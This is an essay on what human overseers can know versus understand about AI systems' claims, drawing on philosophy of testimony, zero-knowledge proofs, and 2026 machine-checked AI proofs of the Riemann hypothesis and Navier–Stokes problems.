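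AlphaZero makes no assertions. We could treat its choice of move as a claim that the move is the best available, but any chess player can understand that claim without learning a new concept. Understanding a more general claim, such as that a certain kind of plan suits a position, would require a new concept. No human or machine in the experiment put such a claim into words. The experiments on new words did produce a word that could appear in a claim, but in nearly every case people already had the concept.

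A fuller test would combine the two. The official's system could call districts with the factor "gloobish", and she could study examples of districts with and without it. She would then judge new districts without the system's help, including some that are damp and under a bird migration route but aren't gloobish. The researchers could also ask her what else to expect if a district is gloobish, such as whether the factor should spread downstream, and compare her answers with the system's predictions. If she did well at both, it would be reasonable to say that she understood the system's claim that a certain valley is gloobish. Her concept might still differ from the system's in unusual cases, but on Peet's view she could still gain knowledge from the claim.

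The chess study gives only modest grounds for optimism. Its pupils were among the best players in the world, and the filters had removed most of the candidate concepts before the grandmasters saw any puzzles. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well ordinary overseers would learn, or about the removed concepts.

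## Knowing that a claim is true without understanding why

Even if the manager believes exactly what the system asserted and knows that it is true, she may still have no idea why her protocol is secure. The system gave her an explanation, but several philosophers doubt that people can come to understand something just by being told.

### Whether testimony can convey understanding

Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can give understanding to someone else. A good teacher can only recreate the conditions that led to her own understanding and hope they work for the student. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy believes him, and so knows why the house burned down. But he doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

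According to Alison Hills, someone like the boy lacks a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is so can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. This suggests the best argument against understanding by testimony, which is that telling people things gives them beliefs, not abilities. The father could add that overloaded wires get hot, and then that a cable under a carpet can overheat, but the boy would still have to be told about each new case, which someone who understands could work out alone.

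Kenneth Boyd replies that some understanding is easy to get. Suppose the father himself heard about the wiring from a fire officer. He already knew how electrical faults start fires, so he understood what had happened as soon as he heard "faulty wiring". Hearers always have to interpret what they are told, and few philosophers think this prevents them from gaining knowledge by testimony. It seems arbitrary to say that the father's equally small effort prevented him from gaining understanding by testimony. Zagzebski's side can answer that the officer supplied one fact and the father supplied the rest. But the father only understood why his house had burned down once the officer had told him.

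An expertise gap therefore doesn't always rule out understanding. The manager's engineer might never have noticed that the tag leaves out the initialisation vector, but once someone points it out, he can see why the omission is dangerous. The manager would know only that it is dangerous, as the boy knows about the wiring.

Federica Malfatti argues that speakers can help others understand things they don't understand themselves. A teacher might copy a theory accurately onto the board without seeing how its parts fit together, and a bright pupil might then see how they do. If she is right, an AI system doesn't have to understand cryptography to help someone else understand it. An opponent can reply that the pupil's own reasoning produces the understanding, and that somebody understood the theory before the teacher copied it out. When an AI system produces a new proof, there may be no person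 who already understands it.

Both sides can accept that an explanation works only if the hearer already has most of what she needs. To find out whether it worked, someone has to ask her questions that the explanation didn't answer.

### Knowing only that an expert said so

Jennifer Lackey describes an oncologist who returns from a day off to see a patient. A competent colleague who has reviewed the patient's test results tells her that he has pancreatic cancer, but gives no details. The oncologist now knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks the oncologist is badly placed to tell the patient flatly that he has cancer, because he has come to her for expert advice. She could not tell him how certain the diagnosis is or which tests support it.

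Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge. It is second-hand because it comes entirely from someone else's word, and isolated because the oncologist knows almost nothing else relevant to it.

Many philosophers think people may assert whatever they know, and they can explain the case differently. Perhaps the oncologist has failed in a professional duty to read the file, or has misled the patient by implying that she has read it. She could avoid the second fault by saying, "My colleague has looked at your results and thinks you have cancer." But even on this explanation, her knowledge isn't enough for her to do her job.

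The manager is in a similar position when she signs the approval form. If the form says "I have assessed this design and consider it secure", a customer's auditor will expect her to answer questions about the design, and she can't. She could honestly write that the system judged the protocol secure, that specialists found no errors in 300 of its earlier claims, and that no human has analysed this design. Her company could then decide whether that is enough. If its rules require someone who can answer for the design, she won't meet that requirement, however reliable the system becomes.

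### Certainty without reasons

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. In these interactive proofs, the verifier becomes sure that a statement is true but learns nothing else, including why it is true.

Suppose a prover claims that it can colour a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard. The prover can show that it has one without revealing it:

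1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, so that every red country might become blue, for instance. It paints the map and covers every country.
2. The verifier picks a border at random.
3. The prover uncovers the two countries on either side. If they match, the verifier rejects the claim. If they differ, the prover covers the map, swaps the colours again, and the two repeat the test.

If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. The verifier therefore has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the prover in each round. The prover's chance of going uncaught for 1,400 rounds is less than one in a million.

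In each round, an honest prover shows the verifier two different colours in random order. The six possible results are equally likely, so she could have produced the same record herself by rolling a die. In this sense, she learns nothing except that the claim is true. On a computer, cryptography replaces the covers, so the guarantee also depends on the cryptography.

Mathematicians can convert the claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a certain length into a claim about colouring a map. A prover could therefore convince a verifier that the theorem is true without showing her any of the proof. This verifier knows that the theorem is true if the graph verifier knew that her graphs were different. She does not know why it is true, and more rounds would only make her more certain that it is.

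### What a proof checker establishes

A machine-checked proof contains every step of its reasoning, but it can be too long for anyone to take in. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

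When Lean accepts a proof, a small program called the kernel has checked that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether the AI system that wrote the steps is honest, or whether it produced thousands of bad arguments first. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, explains that people still have to establish several other things. A day after the release, the two communities reported four checks.

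- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all obtained the same raw proof.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The proof.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They examined an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

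Using different checkers is a sensible precaution, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean, now patched, that allowed a bogus proof to pass. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they never accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust set theory, the computers and the people who reported the checks. That requires much less trust than relying on the model alone, and mathematicians already trusted each other because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, none of them can personally verify every result.

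The checker doesn't establish that an accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this fact, which claimed that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², although at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and that product is −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

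The main example given by Bastounis and colleagues is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different calculation. Elsewhere the code has a different bound and a different argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and OpenAI told the Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

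A reader can therefore know from the Lean code that the theorem about fluids is true, but she can't rely on the code to confirm the paper's reasons. If the paper contains a mistake, someone who studies it carefully could correctly believe the theorem but be wrong about why it is true.

### Whether the theorem is the one in the headline

A proof checker can't establish that a formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will think the theorem is false. In a more complicated case, a similar misreading could make a theorem look like an important discovery.

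Even a correct formal statement may be narrower than news reports about it suggest. A headline that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem may lead readers to think that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force acting on it. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have established versions C and D of the official problem. Those versions allow an outside force on the fluid, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. The official rules count this as a solution, but it doesn't settle what happens without a force. Similarly, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the classical Riemann hypothesis, while Alpöge says he has also proved a more general version.

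Someone who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is far easier than following the proof, because the statement and its definitions are shorter, but it still requires understanding what the theorem says. Likewise, if the manager's company commissioned a machine-checked proof of security, a cryptographer would have to confirm that the proof described the software the company was about to release. If the tag covered the initialisation vector in the formal version but not in the software, the proof would be valid and the product would still have the flaw.

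The recent results have been verified to very different degrees, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts vary the most. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Many have Lean proofs, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the others could contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of outside mathematicians confirmed the results, but the International Business Times says that the group has not endorsed them.

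| Result | Progress on checking | Still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November 2026) | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. | A readable account of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize, hasn't decided whether to award it. |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September 2026) | There is a Lean proof, and the Clay institute says that the problem has "apparently been settled". | The institute's own review, and a check of the written argument. |
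| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 2026) | In late November the Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. | A file of numerical data that a key step depends on. |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October 2026) | Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI says that it will record corrections as new versions and keep the earlier ones public. | Independent checks of many results, especially those without Lean proofs. |

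One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so if Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis is correct, the manuscript's conclusion is true, though its argument could still be bad.

### What kind of knowledge a checked proof provides

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it can be justified without relying on sense experience. Mathematical knowledge is the standard example, but computer proofs seem to threaten that status. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than any person could. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) recalls that mathematicians debated whether this had proved the theorem or only shown that it was true. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone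 who accepted the theorem was relying on empirical evidence that the computer worked.

Tyler Burge argues in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that someone who accepts a theorem because a computer reports it can know it a priori, even though she has to see the screen. Someone who works through a printed proof also has to see the page, but seeing it isn't one of the proof's premises. In Burge's view, sight gives her access to the message, and she is entitled by default to believe it, as she is with any intelligible message. A computer may have no mind, but the rational people who designed it do, which is how his argument leads to the question of other minds.

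Tymoczko's side can reply that the reader depends on the computer in a way she doesn't depend on the ink. She will probably notice a gap in the argument if the ink is smudged, but if a faulty chip makes the computer accept a false theorem, she sees the same message she would see for a true one. Burge can say that human memory also fails without warning, and that we still count long calculations as a priori.

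Burge's account works best for someone who has no particular reason to doubt the machine. People who have heard about the flaw in Lean have such a reason. They can answer the doubt by pointing out that many computers and several different checkers agree about the Riemann proof, but this agreement is empirical evidence, so their knowledge that the hypothesis is true seems at least partly empirical. A defender of Burge could say that the evidence only removes the doubt, and that the original entitlement then supports the belief again.

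It matters little to an overseer whether Burge or Tymoczko is right. People usually gain a priori knowledge by working something out, so it usually comes with reasons. Someone who gains it from a screen in the way Burge describes has none of those reasons, and could not explain why the theorem holds any better than Tymoczko's empirical knower could.

### What an overseer has to do

What an overseer loses by not understanding why a claim is true depends on the task. In the table, the manager knows that her protocol is secure and roughly what that security covers, but she might not understand why it is secure.

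| Task | What knowledge is enough for | What requires understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Approving the launch, if the company has already decided that this kind of security is sufficient | Defending the design to an auditor who asks why it is secure |
| Notice counterevidence | Recognising that a report of decrypted messages conflicts with the claim | Recognising that a discovery about the tags removes one of the reasons for it |
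| Ask the next question | Asking whether the claim covers stolen keys | Asking whether the tag covers the initialisation vector |
| Apply the claim to a new case | Using the same protocol, unchanged, in another office | Judging a modified version of the protocol |

Deciding whether to approve something takes the least understanding. If the company only requires the protocol to be secure against this attack, a manager who knows that it is can make the right decision without understanding why it is secure.

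A manager who knows that a protocol is secure, but not why, is worse off than one who understands it when the design changes. Suppose an engineer wants to save bandwidth by shortening the authentication tag on each message from 128 bits to 16. A manager who understands the design knows that its security depends on attackers being unable to produce a valid tag. A 16-bit tag has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker who can make 100 attempts a second could try them all on an altered message in about 11 minutes. A manager who knows only that the original protocol is secure has no reason to think that the shorter tag matters.

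She can often ask the system about a change, and if it is reliable she will then know the answer. But she has to realise there is something to ask about, which is hard without understanding. She may think that shortening a tag matters no more than choosing a smaller font. The company could instead require the system to review every change, however minor. But the company would then depend on the system to notice which changes matter, and nobody there would notice if it failed.

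Knowing what a claim means can also be enough to draw many conclusions from it. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, so are those results, and anyone who can read them can now use them. Mathematicians can do this without understanding Alpöge's proof because they have understood what the hypothesis says for more than a century and a half. They would need to understand the proof to adapt its methods to a different problem. Similarly, the manager can work out what her protocol's security implies if she understands the definition, but she needs to know why the protocol satisfies the definition before she can predict what will happen to a different design.

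### Whether science needs human understanding

Many mathematicians find a proof without an explanation disappointing. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, but he said in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so mathematicians had hoped for new ideas from a proof more than confirmation. Mathematicians made similar complaints about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

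Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand his own proof. He chose the general approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in this state. Lackey's example partly supports this complaint, because people expect the author of a proof to answer questions about it. But the patient in that example has only the oncologist's word, whereas Alpöge said what he hadn't mastered and published code that anyone could check. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him by comparing the proof to a volume in a library that contains every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge had found the right volume without claiming to have written it in the usual sense, and mathematicians could now start reading it.

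Heidari and Mohseni give a general argument for Maynard's preference. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They say people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would have lost one of the aims of science, which is for a human community to understand the world well enough to explain, challenge and extend what it believes, and to teach the next generation to do the same. They would label a result "verified" once accepted methods had confirmed it, and "understood" only when people could also explain and defend it. Anyone whose argument relied on a result nobody understood would have to say so.

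The opposing view, attributed to the philosopher Ortmann, is that scientists can rely on an AI system as long as its reliability has been established. Scientists have always depended on other people's knowledge, and often on things nobody could explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions matched their measurements extremely well. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the new existence proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. Insisting on understanding can also lead to deaths if it delays a cure.

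Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and they would allow doctors to use a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone can explain how it works. Their strongest reason for also wanting understanding is the practical risk that a system that has been accurate so far won't stay accurate in a new field, or won't pursue human goals. People can't rule out either risk by relying entirely on the system, so they need an independent check, which Heidari and Mohseni think requires humans who understand.

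Machine-checked mathematics weakens this argument in one area. A proof checker such as Lean can independently test a proof that no human understands, as long as someone understands the statement and the checker. Medicine has no equivalent. Clinical trials can establish that a drug works in patients like those in the trial, but a doctor may want to combine it with another drug when no trial has tested the two together. If one drug stops the liver from breaking down the other, a doctor who knows how both act on the body might foresee the problem, but a doctor who knows only that each is safe would have no warning.

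The manager's claim lies between these cases. Cryptographers could have a computer check a proof of security, but the computer couldn't check that the company has kept its keys safe or that the mathematical problems behind the encryption are hard to solve. Someone has to understand the design to see which of these might fail and what would happen if it did.

The manager doesn't have to be the one who understands the design. Heidari and Mohseni require the community as a whole to understand, and its members can divide the work, as a company can leave cryptography to its cryptographer. But they also cite Boyd's warning that a group's understanding is empty if none of its members has to grasp anything. If the cryptographer approved the design because the AI system had, and the manager approved it because the cryptographer had, nobody at the company could say what a shorter tag would do.
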